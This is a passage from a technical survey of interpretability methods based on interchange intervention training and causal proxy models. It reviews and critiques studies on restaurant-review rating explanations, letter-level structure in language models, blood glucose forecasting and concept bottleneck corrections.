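Edit pairs show how much an aspect affects human ratings and a network's predictions. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change to the service raised them by 0.98. The predictions of a BERT model fine-tuned to predict the ratings rose by 1.90 and 1.42 stars, respectively. Service affects BERT's predictions more than it affects human ratings, so a correct account of BERT has to reproduce the 1.42 rather than the human 0.98.

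This is a good reason to take the training label from the network's output on the rewritten review, as Wu and colleagues do, rather than from the human rating. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* provides some support for this in language models with fixed weights. Of the training targets it compares for locating a concept, the model's own output distribution worked best, and it helped when the model's answer was wrong.

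### What the proxy swaps

Wu and colleagues built two variants. Both start with the original network's weights, and the original stays frozen during training.

The *input variant* adds a new token to the end of the review to specify the change, such as "food becomes negative". Each change has its own token. The proxy learns to predict, from the original review and the token, what the original network would output for the rewritten review. This is simple, but it doesn't give a concept any particular place in the network.

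The *hidden variant* uses interchange intervention training. Wu and colleagues assign each aspect a slice of 192 numbers in the activation at one token position. In BERT, they use the tenth of twelve layers, where the four slices take up all 768 numbers at that position. A training step for changing the food from positive to negative goes as follows:

1. Take an edit pair, with one review that praises the food and a rewritten version that criticises it.
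2. Run the original network on the rewritten version and record its probabilities for the five ratings. These are the label.
3. Pick a source, which can be any training review with a negative label for food. It may be about another restaurant and have any labels for the other three aspects.
4. Run the proxy on the source and copy the food slice.
5. Run the proxy on the review that praises the food, overwrite its food slice with the copy, and let the remaining layers compute a rating.
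6. Adjust the proxy's weights to bring this rating closer to the label.

In this step the proxy doesn't receive the rewritten review, so its only information about the change in food comes from the copied slice. The source review may also describe different service, but the label reflects only the change in food. If the food slice also carries information about service, copying it brings in the source's service information and raises the loss. Such leaks would be easiest to penalise if every source review differed from the input review in all the other aspects, but Wu and colleagues didn't require this.

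The full loss has three terms:

L = L(mimic) + L(probe) + 3 · L(swap)

L(swap) is the loss from step 6. L(mimic) compares the proxy with the original network on unedited reviews, which keeps their ordinary predictions close. L(probe) trains a small concept probe on each slice to predict the label of its aspect. The input variant has no slices to probe, so its loss is L(mimic) plus three times its own version of L(swap).

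### Finding a counterfactual nobody wrote

Few datasets contain human rewrites, so Wu and colleagues substitute another real review that has the desired value for one aspect and the same labels for the other three. This matching requires no new writing, but the two reviews describe different meals. In one matched pair, the first review reads "food was decent but not great" and the second praises "good service and wonderful food". According to the labels, only the service differs, but the second diner clearly liked the food more.

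Training on many pairs averages out accidental differences like this one, but not differences that tend to accompany the change. If diners who praise the service also praise the food more warmly, the proxy will attribute some of the food's effect to the service.

The user needs neither kind of pair after training. To estimate what the original network would predict for a new review if the food were bad, the user copies the food slice from any training review labeled as having bad food.

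### Measuring the error

Suppose BERT's probabilities for one to five stars are (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for a review and (0.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0) for a version rewritten to describe bad food. The actual effect of the rewrite is the second set minus the first, (0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.4, −0.2). If the proxy's probabilities after the swap are (0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0), the estimated effect is these minus BERT's probabilities for the original review, (0.1, 0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.2). The explanation error is the distance between the actual and estimated effects, averaged over all edit pairs in the test set.

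Abraham and colleagues use three distances. In this example, the straight-line distance is 0.2, the cosine distance is 0.03, and the difference between the lengths of the two effects is 0.14. Both effects subtract BERT's prediction for the original review, so that prediction cancels in the straight-line distance, which therefore equals the distance between the proxy's edited prediction and BERT's prediction for the rewritten review.

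Wu and colleagues explained four networks: BERT, its relative RoBERTa, the language model GPT-2, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design. They compared the proxies with these alternatives:

- *Best earlier result*: the lowest error of any method previously tested on CEBaB, chosen separately for each network and distance. None of these methods learned from pairs.
- *S-Learner*: a model that predicts the four aspects from the text and then uses a logistic regression on them to imitate the network's output. The user changes an aspect between the two stages, as in a concept bottleneck model.
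- *GPT-3*: a large language model that sees a few example pairs and rewrites the review itself. The original network then reads the result.

The table shows the straight-line errors that Wu and colleagues report, where lower is better:

| Network | Best earlier | GPT-3, matched pairs | Input proxy, matched pairs | Hidden proxy, matched pairs | GPT-3, human pairs | Input proxy, human pairs | Hidden proxy, human pairs |
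|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Both proxies clearly improve on the earlier methods, but Wu and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that the proxies do so "in every evaluation setting by a large margin". When the hidden proxy for RoBERTa learns from matched pairs, it only ties with the best earlier result on the difference in length (0.45).

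The earlier methods had no pairs to learn from, which put them at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the S-Learner the human-written texts as well, but its error for BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. They conclude that extra data alone doesn't explain the proxies' advantage. However, the S-Learner is a weak control because it reduces every review to four labels and can't use the rest of the text.

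GPT-3 is the stronger alternative to the proxies. Given human pairs as examples, it tied with them on BERT, did slightly worse on RoBERTa and GPT-2, and slightly better on the LSTM. It also explains the original network directly, without training a copy. Wu and colleagues object that it is slow and expensive to query, although about 4,000 rewrites cost them only around $50.

Human pairs led to much lower errors than matched pairs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the quality of the human pairs. But the human pairs also draw on more texts, with 19,684 pairs from 11,728 texts, compared with 74,574 matched pairs from only 1,755. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, a larger pool of source texts made up for the lack of careful pairing, so matched pairs from a larger collection might do better than they did here.

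### What the swap loss contributes

Wu and colleagues retrained the hidden proxy without each of its two extra terms, using human pairs. They also tried the swaps on the original network with no further training. The results for BERT were:

| Version | Straight-line error | Cosine error | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Without the probe term | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
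| Without the swap term | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Original network, no training | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Macro-F1 measures ordinary accuracy. It combines precision and recall for each star rating and averages over the five ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones.

Training the slices only to encode the aspects barely changed the straight-line error compared with no training. Swaps worked only when the loss also made the network use the slices. Geiger and colleagues and Laguna and colleagues found the same weakness in multitask training. Their experiments used quite different images and tasks, which makes the pattern more convincing.

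The source's label also matters. With human pairs, choosing sources by their human label gave RoBERTa an error of 0.47, choosing them at random gave 0.72, and choosing them by the prediction of the proxy's own concept probe gave 0.44. A concept probe can therefore pick a suitable source without anyone having to label it. The edit still copies its new values from a real review, rather than producing them through the probe.

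Swaps can affect more than the intended aspect. Wu and colleagues used the BERT proxy to remove the influence of food by copying slices from reviews that didn't mention food. This weakened the correlation between the food label and the predicted rating by 57.5%, but it also changed the correlations for the other aspects. Some of that may be unavoidable, since diners who enjoy the food probably tend to like the other aspects too.

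The results for the hidden variant may be slightly optimistic. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and slice size after comparing several options, and their plots of this comparison show scores on the test set.

### Replacing the original network

Wu and colleagues propose that a proxy "can simply replace" the network it imitates. Users would then get a model that makes the same predictions and also responds to concept edits. This requires the proxy to predict well when nobody edits anything. The Macro-F1 scores were:

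| Network | Original | Input proxy, matched pairs | Hidden proxy, matched pairs | Input proxy, human pairs | Hidden proxy, human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

The proxies for the first three networks lost little or no accuracy, while the LSTM's lost up to 0.06 in Macro-F1. Two models with equal scores can still make different predictions, because their mistakes can fall on different reviews. Macro-F1 doesn't measure how often two models disagree, which a restaurant site would want to know if it swapped one for the other.

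When a proxy is itself used to make predictions, its edits need to explain those predictions. Wu and colleagues tested this by comparing each proxy's edited prediction with the same proxy's prediction for the rewritten review. For the hidden variant with human pairs, the straight-line error was 0.38 for BERT and 0.42 for the LSTM, down from 0.45 and 0.54 when the edits were used to explain the original network. Across all networks, distances and kinds of pair, the hidden proxies' edits explained the proxies' own predictions better than the original networks' predictions in 22 of 24 comparisons.

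Wu and colleagues also claim this improvement for the input variant, but its twelve errors with matched pairs are all identical to the original network's. Either these proxies copied the original almost perfectly or the same figures went into both tables.

An error of 0.38 is almost half that of the untrained network, so editing the food slice in a deployed proxy would often give a noticeably different prediction from rewriting the review. It is also unclear whether such edits would make wrong predictions more accurate, because the explanation error only compares one model's output with another's. CEBaB's human ratings of the rewritten reviews would allow a direct test.

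If the original network stays in use, a user can edit the proxy to estimate how the original's prediction would change if the food were bad, but the edits don't show how the original arrives at its predictions. The food slice affects the proxy's rating because training put information about food there. Swapping the same slice in the original BERT gave an error of 0.80, so the original evidently doesn't store that information in those 192 numbers. A bank that had to explain a past decision by its old model could use a proxy to estimate what that model would have decided with different inputs, but not to identify which of its internal features led to the decision.

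Even the proxy's slices don't always affect the prediction as their names suggest. Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly each slice pushed the prediction towards a good rating for a review that praises the waiters and the pasta but complains about loud music and tasteless decorations. Without the probe term in the loss, the scores were sensible: +1.11 for food, +1.16 for service and −0.98 for noise. With the full loss, food scored −0.88 despite the praise for the pasta. This is only one review, but the version that gave the wrong sign has the lower explanation error.

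*CAuSE* keeps the original classifier and freezes its weights. A language model writes an explanation from the classifier's encoding of an input, and a second classifier makes a prediction from that explanation. Imitation and swap losses train these added parts to match the original classifier. The original's accuracy therefore doesn't change, but users can edit only the added parts.

### Missing concepts and imperfect rewrites

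Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, object that causal proxy models assume a complete set of labelled concepts. They show that a linear model of a network's output gives wrong estimates of the labelled concepts' effects when it omits other concepts correlated with them. To make up for the missing concepts, their method adds *pseudo-concepts*, which are combinations of the network's activation values that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts.

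They tested this on CEBaB by hiding one or two of the four aspects. For BERT, the S-Learner's straight-line error rose from 1.10 with one aspect hidden to 1.29 with two. The input proxy's error rose only from 0.98 to 1.01, and MCCE's from 0.99 to 1.02. These errors are not on the same scale as those of Wu and colleagues. MCCE had a clearer advantage in cosine distance when two aspects were hidden.

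Gao and Chen trained the proxy on human-edited pairs, which largely protects it from this problem. A worker who changes only what a review says about the food leaves its comments about noise alone, even if nobody has labelled them. Matched pairs don't give this protection, because developers can match reviews only on labelled aspects. The objection is probably much stronger for proxies trained on matched pairs, which most developers would have to use.

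In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) question the human rewrites. A worker's edit is only a guess at what the review would have been, but CEBaB uses it as the truth. CEBaB's reviews are also short, with just four concepts. In LIBERTy, an explicit causal model generates at least eight concept values for each text, and the language model GPT-4o writes the text from them. To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept, update every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text with the same persona and template. The three datasets consist of job applications, posts about medical symptoms and interviews with nurses.

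Earlier work had found that rewriting by language models beat matching on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy the best matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts.

Their experiments don't include causal proxy models, but the same suspicion applies. Proxies trained on human edits had their lowest errors on a test set of human edits, and some of that success may come from learning how workers edit. LIBERTy would be a hard test for these proxies because its training data contains no counterfactuals. A proxy would have to learn from matched pairs, and few pairs among 500 texts with eight or more concepts would match on all but one concept. Matching would also give the wrong label whenever one concept affects another. In the job applications,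 for example, gender influences education, so a counterfactual that changes gender may have to change education too.

LIBERTy has its own weakness, since GPT-4o wrote all its texts. Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" for this reason, and they don't claim that their causal models describe the real world. CEBaB's counterfactuals are less exact, but they start from reviews that people wrote.

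Researchers also use CEBaB for networks with built-in concepts. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) reports that its models respond more strongly to concept interventions than ordinary concept bottleneck models, and counts this as an improvement because all the concepts are relevant. But a response can also be too strong, as BERT's is for service, and researchers can use edit pairs to check for this.

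*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) turns CEBaB into a reasoning task by replacing the star rating with the most common label among a review's concepts. A program can compute the right answer after any change to the concept labels, so ordinary interchange intervention training would work without rewritten reviews. But the network would learn to count labels, and the count may not match the star rating, since a diner who hated the food but liked the music and decor may still give the restaurant one star.

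## Interchange training for spelling in language models and for blood glucose forecasts

Spelling and blood glucose, unlike restaurant reviews, have rules for what would happen if one variable changed. The rules of spelling are exact. Reversing "abc" gives "cba", and if the "c" were a "d", the result would be "dba". For blood glucose, physiology has approximate equations for the effects of food and insulin. Two studies have used such rules as the causal model for interchange intervention training (IIT) and measured how the training affected ordinary accuracy. IIT made a language model better at every spelling task, sometimes only slightly. In the glucose study, the gains were small and depended on how the researchers arranged the network's connections.

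### Word pieces hide their letters

For most language models, software first cuts text into *word pieces* from a fixed vocabulary. The network then receives one learned list of numbers for each piece, rather than its letters. If "kitten" is a single piece, its numbers don't have to encode the two t's.

Models learn some spelling from their training text, but how much varies widely, even among fairly recent models. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B correctly spelled 94.41% of the word pieces in its test and Amber-6.7B only 58.86%, though the set of pieces differed between models. All the models were at least 94% accurate on the first letter and did worse on later ones.

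Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, used IIT to give each letter of a word piece a fixed place in the activation. They worked with T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters that represents each word piece with 512 numbers after its first layer. They assigned the first 16 numbers to the piece's first letter, the next 16 to its second, and so on for up to 16 letters. The letters take up 256 numbers, which leaves the other 256 for everything else, such as the word's meaning.

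For the reversal task, the causal model has one variable per letter and outputs the letters in reverse order. Suppose the base is "abc" and the source is "def". Copying the source's first letter into the base's third position should change the output from "cba" to "dba". The researchers make the same change in the network by copying the 16 numbers for "d" into the block that held "c", and train it to output "dba".

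This is a *type-level* interchange because a letter can move to a different position, as digits could in the typed swaps on the pointer task. If swaps only connected matching positions, the network could use unrelated codes for "d" in first place and "d" in third place. Type-level swaps push it towards a single code for each letter.

### Six tasks with letters

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each of six tasks:

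- *Reversal*: turn "txpraa" into "aarpxt".
- *Unit conversion*: convert 1.23 m to 123 cm by moving the decimal point.
- *Unscrambling*: turn "tkneti" into "kitten".
- *Single-word spelling correction*: turn "misspellde" into "misspelled".
- *Spelling correction in context*: change "actuall" to "actual" before "name" but to "actually" before "happy".
- *Word search*: find a backward word that fits a clue, such as a colour hidden in "augustmacaronihsilgneerg".

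For reversal and unit conversion, a simple rule gives the correct output after any swap. The other tasks depend on which strings are English words, so no short rule covers them. For these tasks, the researchers kept only swaps that turned one training input into another, and used the second input's label as the correct output.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct. "Unseen" means the test inputs contain word pieces that never occurred in fine-tuning. "Letters in" is T5-small with its input split into letters. ByT5 is a model five times larger that reads and writes text byte by byte.

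| Test | Word pieces | Word pieces, IIT | Letters in | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, seen | 49.29 | 59.72 | 53.42 | 99.22 |
| Reversal, unseen | 0.25 | 28.01 | 17.94 | 99.09 |
| Unit conversion, seen | 86.84 | 95.02 | 94.07 | 99.68 |
| Unit conversion, unseen | 65.00 | 67.65 | 79.08 | 84.39 |
| Unscrambling, seen | 97.80 | 98.97 | 99.46 | 99.19 |
| Unscrambling, unseen | 2.91 | 72.63 | 72.96 | 74.71 |
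| Single-word correction, seen | 69.29 | 77.02 | 78.54 | 76.14 |
| Single-word correction, unseen | 63.21 | 63.91 | 82.08 | 80.08 |
| Single-word correction, real typos | 44.85 | 51.79 | 55.59 | 31.32 |
| Correction that depends on context | 36.59 | 46.55 | 45.26 | 33.66 |
| Word search, unseen | 24.07 | 61.27 | 85.74 | 68.62 |
| Word search, hardest version | 64.13 | 64.82 | 51.11 | 57.52 |

IIT improved the word-piece model by between 0.6 and 10.4 points on all ten tests without unseen pieces, including three easier tests that the table leaves out. So the imposed structure didn't hurt ordinary accuracy on any task. Training took 2.5 times as long with IIT, but running the model afterwards required no extra computation.

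It is less certain that the swaps themselves caused the improvement, because Huang and colleagues didn't compare IIT with plain data augmentation. In reversal and unit conversion, swaps create strings that aren't in the training data, and those extra examples could explain the gains. They can't explain the gain in single-word correction, where every altered string was already a training example and accuracy on seen pieces still rose by nearly eight points.

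Models that both read and write single letters or bytes, such as ByT5, still did much better on the purely mechanical tasks, reversal and unit conversion. Huang and colleagues claim that IIT gives the best models for tasks combining spelling, meaning and context. This claim is based on leads of 1.29 points in context-dependent correction and 0.69 points in the hardest word search, and they don't report how much results varied between runs. GPT-3, a far larger model that also reads word pieces, scored 78.40% on context-dependent correction when given examples in its prompt.

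The mistakes in the hardest word search show how much the network came to rely on letters. The word-piece model's answer was in the puzzle, spelled backwards, 67.80% of the time. IIT raised this to 72.96% without making the answers fit the clue less often. ByT5's answers were in the puzzle 99.68% of the time but fitted the clue only 57.67% of the time, compared with 67.97% for the IIT model.

### Reading and writing a letter

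Huang and colleagues plotted the 16-number blocks in two dimensions. After IIT, the blocks formed a separate cluster for each letter, with vowels near each other. Blocks from the same places in the ordinary model formed no such clusters. The ordinary model may still encode letters elsewhere in its activation, since the plots cover only the numbers that IIT had reserved for letters. Huang and colleagues didn't train a probe to read letters from the blocks, and they don't report interchange accuracy for this network.

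The tests on unseen pieces are better evidence, because they involve an edit. An unseen piece has no trained letter blocks, so the researchers built some:

1. Run the model on 2,000 training examples and average all the blocks for "a", all the blocks for "b", and so on.
2. Replace the unseen piece with pieces that the model knows. To reverse "stressed", for instance, they used the pieces of "smargana".
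3. Overwrite the letter blocks with the averages for s, t, r, e, s, s, e and d.
4. Run the rest of the model.

Using a stored average avoids a difficulty with IIT on X-rays, where adding an effusion means choosing another patient to copy it from. In a version of the model that reads word pieces but writes single letters, IIT with averaged blocks raised the share of strings with unseen pieces that were reversed correctly from 5.73% to 87.72%. If mistakes on different letters were independent, 88% on eight-letter strings would mean getting about 98% of the letters right. The version that also writes word pieces reached only 28.01%, probably because it had to turn the reversed letters back into pieces.

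The averages also give the model the correct spelling, which the ordinary model has to infer. The large gains on unseen pieces, such as the 70 points in unscrambling, therefore show that the network uses letters written into its activation, not that IIT taught it to spell new pieces. The model with letters in its input also gets the spelling, and it did about as well on unscrambling and much better on single-word correction.

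A developer who only wants a model that can spell has simpler options. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) changes only the layer that turns word pieces into numbers, so it works with existing vocabularies and other kinds of network. IIT is more useful for changing the network's internal representation of a letter and getting the corresponding output.

### A diabetes simulator as the causal model

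People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin and have to inject it, so they need to know how a meal will affect their blood glucose. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) trained small networks to forecast glucose 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. Their causal model was *simglucose*, an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some preclinical trials.

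The simulator tracks 13 quantities. Glucose passes from solid food in the stomach to liquid in the stomach, then to the intestine, the blood plasma, the body's tissues and the fluid under the skin. Insulin passes from the injection site into the plasma, the liver and the fluid between cells. An equation gives each quantity's rate of change. For liquid food in the stomach, for example, it is

dx₂/dt = k_max · x₁ − k_gut · x₂

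where x₁ is the glucose in solid food, x₂ the glucose in liquid food, k_max the rate at which the stomach grinds food and k_gut the rate at which it empties.

The networks forecast glucose in a single step, while the simulator advances through time. Esponera and Cinà therefore collapsed the time dimension, so that each quantity appears once in the causal graph. This created two loops, because glucose flows both ways between plasma and tissue, and insulin flows both ways between plasma and liver. To remove the loops, they deleted some terms from the equations, producing an "amended" simulator.

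They built each network from small modules, each with a linear layer, and compared three mappings from the graph:

- *Tree*: 13 modules, one per quantity, connected in the same way as the causal graph. They tried versions with 128 and 256 hidden units per module.
- *Parallel*: the same 13 modules with no connections between them.
- *Joint*: like the tree, but with one module for plasma and tissue glucose and one for plasma and liver insulin, so that each loop falls inside a module.

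Interchange training for blood glucose forecasts runs the network on two virtual patients and copies one module's output from the second patient's run into the first's. The simulator makes the same change to the matching quantity, and the simulator's resulting forecast becomes the network's training target. The swap loss has a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.25.

The network's inputs were 20 numbers, including earlier glucose readings, the meal's carbohydrates and the insulin dose. They didn't include the 51 constants that describe each patient's metabolism, which are expensive to measure. Esponera and Cinà generated 200 virtual patients for training and validation, and tested the network on the simulator's own 30 patients. They generated the 200 from distributions based on those same 30, so the test patients weren't entirely new.

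### Small gains on the simplified simulator

In the first experiment, the amended simulator supplied both the glucose values to predict and the targets for swaps, so the causal model matched the data exactly. The table compares the 256-unit tree with and without IIT. Each figure is an average over ten runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Minutes after breakfast | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, IIT | Absolute error, ordinary (mg/dL) | Absolute error, IIT (mg/dL) |
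|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 301 (118) | 256 (64) | 12.93 | 12.04 |
| 45 | 560 (126) | 539 (133) | 17.55 | 16.98 |
| 60 | 981 (327) | 885 (175) | 23.30 | 22.01 |
| 120 | 705 (203) | 643 (86) | 19.39 | 19.03 |

IIT lowered the error at every horizon, but by at most 1.3 mg/dL, while a patient's glucose can range from 40 to 400 mg/dL. The study's text reports reductions of about 16 and 23 mg/dL at 30 and 45 minutes, but those figures match the IIT network's root-mean-square errors. The actual reductions are about 1.4 and 0.5 mg/dL.

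None of the four differences in squared error is much larger than its standard error, and Esponera and Cinà ran no significance tests. The more noticeable effect was on the spread between runs, which roughly halved at three of the four horizons.

They also measured the swap error for each module to find out which parts of the physiology the network had learned least well. They single out plasma and tissue glucose, which have the most complicated equations. But at 30 minutes the errors for these two were 1.30 and 1.33, compared with 1.21 for nine of the other modules, in a single run with a standard deviation of about 1. The nine identical errors may mean that swapping those modules hardly changed the forecast in either model, in which case a low error would be as uninformative as the easy swaps in the conjunction network.

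The swap errors are also suspiciously small. Swapping a patient with herself gives an ordinary forecast, and ordinary forecasts had a root-mean-square error of about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes, so the two kinds of error are probably not on the same scale.

### The full simulator and the choice of wiring

In the second experiment, Esponera and Cinà kept all the simulator's terms, so a network without loops could only approximate the causal model. The table gives the average squared error without and with IIT.

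| Network | 30 min | 45 min | 60 min | 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 185 / 150 | 681 / 667 | 1,359 / 1,302 | 3,697 / 1,682 |
| Tree, 256 units | 379 / 359 | – / 814 | 1,710 / 1,563 | 2,034 / 1,756 |
| Tree, 128 units | 304 / 245 | 814 / 906 | 977 / 1,284 | 1,772 / 1,956 |
| Joint | 288 / 359 | 875 / 849 | 1,719 / 1,528 | 5,559 / 1,980 |

The dash replaces a published value that repeats the 60-minute result, apparently by mistake. The absolute error for that case is also lower with IIT (22.87) than without it (25.57).

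IIT helped in 12 of the 16 comparisons and hurt in four. Its two largest gains, at 120 minutes for the parallel and joint networks, reflect a few runs without IIT that had very large errors, since the standard deviations there exceed the averages. Three of the four comparisons where IIT hurt are for the 128-unit tree, and these are doubtful because that network's absolute errors without IIT nearly match those of the larger tree on the amended simulator. Figures from the two experiments may have been mixed up.

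Esponera and Cinà conclude that a network architecture that resembles the causal model helps. Their results support this only weakly. IIT also improved the parallel network at every horizon, although its modules aren't connected. Among the IIT networks, the parallel one had the lowest error at three of the four horizons. At 120 minutes, it forecast between about 140 and 180 mg/dL for nearly every patient. The tree distinguished more between patients but had a larger error, so its distinctions made the forecasts less accurate overall. Putting the loops inside joint modules didn't help either.

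The best squared errors that Esponera and Cinà report for a tree on the full simulator are 182 at 30 minutes and 1,340 at 60. An earlier model that also uses physiology had much lower errors, 101 and 509, but they point out that its developers tested it on only ten virtual patients.

### Networks and programs as causal models

More recent work does not need domain knowledge because it uses another network, or a computer program, as the causal model. *CAuSE* uses the final layers of the classifier it explains as its causal model. The explainer ends in a copy of those layers, so the alignment pairs each neuron with its counterpart, and training swaps a random 20% of neurons in both at once.

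The test in *CAuSE* resembles a concept edit made by search. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's activation until the classifier's prediction changes, then checks whether the explainer's prediction changes in the same way. The score combines how often the explainer produces a usable prediction with how often those predictions agree with the classifier's. The full method scored highest in 10 of 12 pairings of classifier and dataset. For one classifier of hateful memes, it scored 53, compared with 18 for training on explanations alone. The share of predictions that were usable rose from 10% to 50%, but the share of those that agreed with the classifier fell from 83% to 55%.

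The explanations often became less like human ones, and agreement on unedited inputs fell in some pairings, in one case from 97% to 80%. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the swap loss from that of a penalty that keeps the copied layers' weights close to the originals, so the gains may not be due to IIT alone.

An exact causal model doesn't guarantee success. Gupta and colleagues trained the 85 main transformers in their benchmark to 100% interchange accuracy on validation data, using small programs as causal models, but the same procedure failed on most of the programs in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*

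*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found that language models did better on unfamiliar inputs when part of their training used random values written into the signal they report. These values came from a wider range than normal so that the models couldn't easily ignore them. The advantage over ordinary training appeared to be larger when the models' reports of unaltered signals were less accurate.

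### Where to put a variable, and what a wrong rule does

The best layer for a variable seems to depend on when the network can compute the variable and when it has to use it. Huang and colleagues found early layers best for letters in tasks that involve meaning, since later layers have to combine the letters into words. For reversal, the choice of layer mattered less because the layers that write the output can do the reversing. This fits the earlier results, in which handwritten digits required an early layer and the relation between two phrases required a later one. A digit is visible in one part of the image, whereas BERT has to process both phrases before it can compare them.

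The glucose study offers less guidance, because copying the causal graph into the network's structure brought no clear advantage. It does show that deleting the simulator's loops to make a causal model fit also made the patients easier to predict. With IIT, 99% of the tree's 120-minute forecasts on the amended simulator fell in the zones that doctors consider clinically acceptable, compared with 60% on the full simulator. Ordinary training, which doesn't use the causal model, also had a far lower squared error on the amended simulator (705 against 2,034). Esponera and Cinà acknowledge that the amended simulator doesn't fully reflect how glucose and insulin interact, although its values stayed within a clinically safe distance of the full simulator's.

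With real patients, the swap loss and the ordinary loss would conflict, which happens in neither experiment. Suppose the simulator predicts 180 mg/dL for a patient whose glucose is actually 140, and a swap changes a quantity that has no effect on her forecast. The swap loss then pulls the network towards 180 and the ordinary loss towards 140. With squared errors and the study's weights, the combined loss is lowest at 0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 140 = 170, which is wrong by 30 mg/dL. Esponera and Cinà warn that IIT will align a network with a faulty causal model just as it would with a correct one, and suggest testing this in future by adding deliberate errors to the simulator.

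A causal model can also be right for some inputs and wrong for others, which an average interchange accuracy hides. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for finding the inputs on which the causal model holds. It links two inputs if swapping a variable between them, in either direction, gives the output the causal model predicts, then searches for groups with at least 98% of the possible links. The method analyses networks after training, but a developer could use these groups to decide which examples to include in the swap loss and which to leave to ordinary training.

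## Whether training on simulated corrections makes corrected predictions better

Fine-tuning for intervenability trains a head on simulated corrections, using the dataset's concept labels in place of a doctor's corrections. Researchers have studied this training most in models with a concept layer, where a correction overwrites a concept's value and needs no search. The training often makes corrections less likely to make predictions worse. It is less certain that the training improves corrected predictions, because common measures of success also improve when a model responds less to corrections or predicts worse without them.

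### Random and learned corrections

*RandInt*, short for random intervention, is the simplest method. For each concept in each training example, it randomly and independently either keeps the predicted value or replaces it with the true one. The head predicts from the resulting mixture, and training lowers the loss of that prediction. With thirteen concepts and a 25% chance of replacement, an image gets about three corrections on average, and about one image in 42 gets none.

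Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced RandInt in 2022 with the *concept embedding model* (CEM), a variant of the CBM that gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single one. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, describe how it works. For each concept, the network computes one list, c⁺, that stands for its presence and another, c⁻, that stands for its absence. The head receives the mixture

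p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A user who marks the concept as present sets p to 1, and the head then receives c⁺ alone. Random corrections during training expose the head to such unmixed lists before a user produces one.

Laguna and colleagues train black-box networks in a similar way, but they always correct half of the concepts, so the head never trains on an activation with no edits or only one. Choosing each concept for correction independently, with a low probability, would include some of these activations in training. This might protect the accuracy of unedited predictions, but the 2024 experiments didn't try it.

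*IntCEM* (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random choice of concepts to correct with a learned policy. During training, the policy picks concepts one after another, and the loss includes predictions made along the sequence. This prepares the model for the corrections it will receive if users follow the policy. A learned policy could also choose the edits used to fine-tune a black box, but Laguna and colleagues chose theirs at random.

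### One correction that changes several concepts

In an ordinary CBM, correcting "effusion" leaves the value for "enlarged heart" unchanged, even if the two often occur together. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small module to a trained CBM that estimates how the concepts vary together. It treats their logits (the scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities) as draws from a multivariate normal distribution. If the user sets concept a to the logit η, the expected logit of concept b becomes

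μ_b + (Σ_ab / Σ_aa)(η − μ_a)

where μ is the expected logit before the correction, Σ_aa the variance of a, and Σ_ab the covariance of a and b. Suppose both concepts start at a logit of 0, or 50%, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Correcting the first to a logit of 3, or 95%, moves the second to 2.4, or about 92%.

Only the new module needs training, and the researchers trained it in two ways. One used the ordinary predictions. The other set a fixed number of randomly chosen concepts to their true values, computed the loss, and averaged it over several random choices for each image. They tested both versions on the bird photographs of CUB:

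| Model | Accuracy without corrections | Area under intervention curve | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 67.4% | 0.955 | 7,204 |
| Stochastic CBM, trained from scratch | 65.5% | 0.967 | 8,134 |
| Post-hoc module, trained without corrections | 68.4% | 0.968 | 740 |
| Post-hoc module, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 0.970 | 14,084 |

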